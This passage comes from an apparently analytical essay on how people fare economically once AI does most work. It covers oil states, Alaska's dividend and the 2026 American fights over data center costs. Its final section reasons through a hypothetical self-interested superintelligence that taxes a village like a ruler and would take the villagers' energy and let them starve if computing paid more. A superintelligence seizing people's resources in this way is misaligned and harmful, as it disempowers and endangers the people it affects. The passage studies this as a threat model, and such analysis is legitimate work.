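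Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test of this argument. Some have done what Kulveit and colleagues fear, such as Equatorial Guinea, where oil made the country one of Africa's richest per person while much of the population stayed poor. Kuwait and Qatar treat their citizens generously without taxing their incomes, but most of the people who live there are foreign workers, who get far less. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, though they are weaker evidence on whether weak institutions can improve under it. None of them tests the whole argument, because every oil state still needs people to staff its police, hospitals and army.

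Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, once oil was paying for the government. Its dividend has lasted more than 40 years, which supports the optimists. But in 2016, falling oil revenue led the governor to cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. The legislature has since set the amount each year, usually well below what the old formula would give. The fund's principal has fared better because the state constitution forbids spending it. A constitutional guarantee would probably protect people longer than one that legislators can change in an ordinary budget.

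Smith answers the pessimists that real societies don't seem to let a few people own everything while the rest die. American politics in 2026 gives him some support. Mayors, governors, Congress and the president all joined the argument over data centers because they had added a few percent to most household bills. People in both parties were concerned, and Boak and Daly report that the original pledge did little to reassure voters. People who react this strongly to a few dollars a month seem unlikely to accept losing their heating without protest.

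But those voters still do nearly all the country's work and pay most of its taxes, so their success doesn't show what would happen once they no longer did. The same events also show an early form of the pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Data center construction has become one of the main drivers of American growth, and slowing it could help China. Trump told the governors and executives, "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it." A town, state or country that reasons this way will expect to lose out if it protects its residents and others don't.

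Smith's claim is also about how societies treat their own members, so it offers little reassurance to people who depend on decisions made abroad, as in Bengal and Pakistan. A country with no AI industry would have no AI companies to tax or data centers to cap, but its people could still have to pay the world price of fuel.

### Would a superintelligence leave people their property?

All these protections depend on governments still being able to enforce the law. If they couldn't, a superintelligence that cared only about itself might be free to take whatever it wanted. According to one line of economic reasoning from 2025, taking everything would often be a mistake even then.

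If there were several such superintelligences, people could move to whichever took the least, so each would have to restrain itself to keep them. This would protect people's skills better than their land, because they can't take land with them when they move.

A single superintelligence would face no such competition, but it would still lose by ruining people whose work it could tax. Suppose a village produces $100 of goods a day when it keeps everything, and $1 less for each percentage point that its ruler takes. The ruler gets the most by taking half. The village then produces $50, of which the ruler gets $25 and the villagers keep $25. If the villagers need $30 to survive, the ruler can take 45% instead, which leaves them $30.25 and gives the ruler $24.75, only 25 cents a day less than before.

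A ruler that planned to leave soon would care less about the village's future. But the villagers could refuse to deliver goods the ruler still wanted, so it might do better by paying for those goods over time than by robbing the village now. People are worse off in each of these cases than in the one before, but the superintelligence doesn't take everything in any of them.

As with the sunlight in Yudkowsky's argument, people are safe only if what they produce is worth more to the superintelligence than the energy they use. In the village, the superintelligence gets $24.75 a day in return for leaving the villagers their energy. If it could earn $30 a day by running computers on that energy, it would do better to take the energy and let the village starve. Competition between superintelligences wouldn't change this, since each would gain more from the energy than from what the villagers produce.
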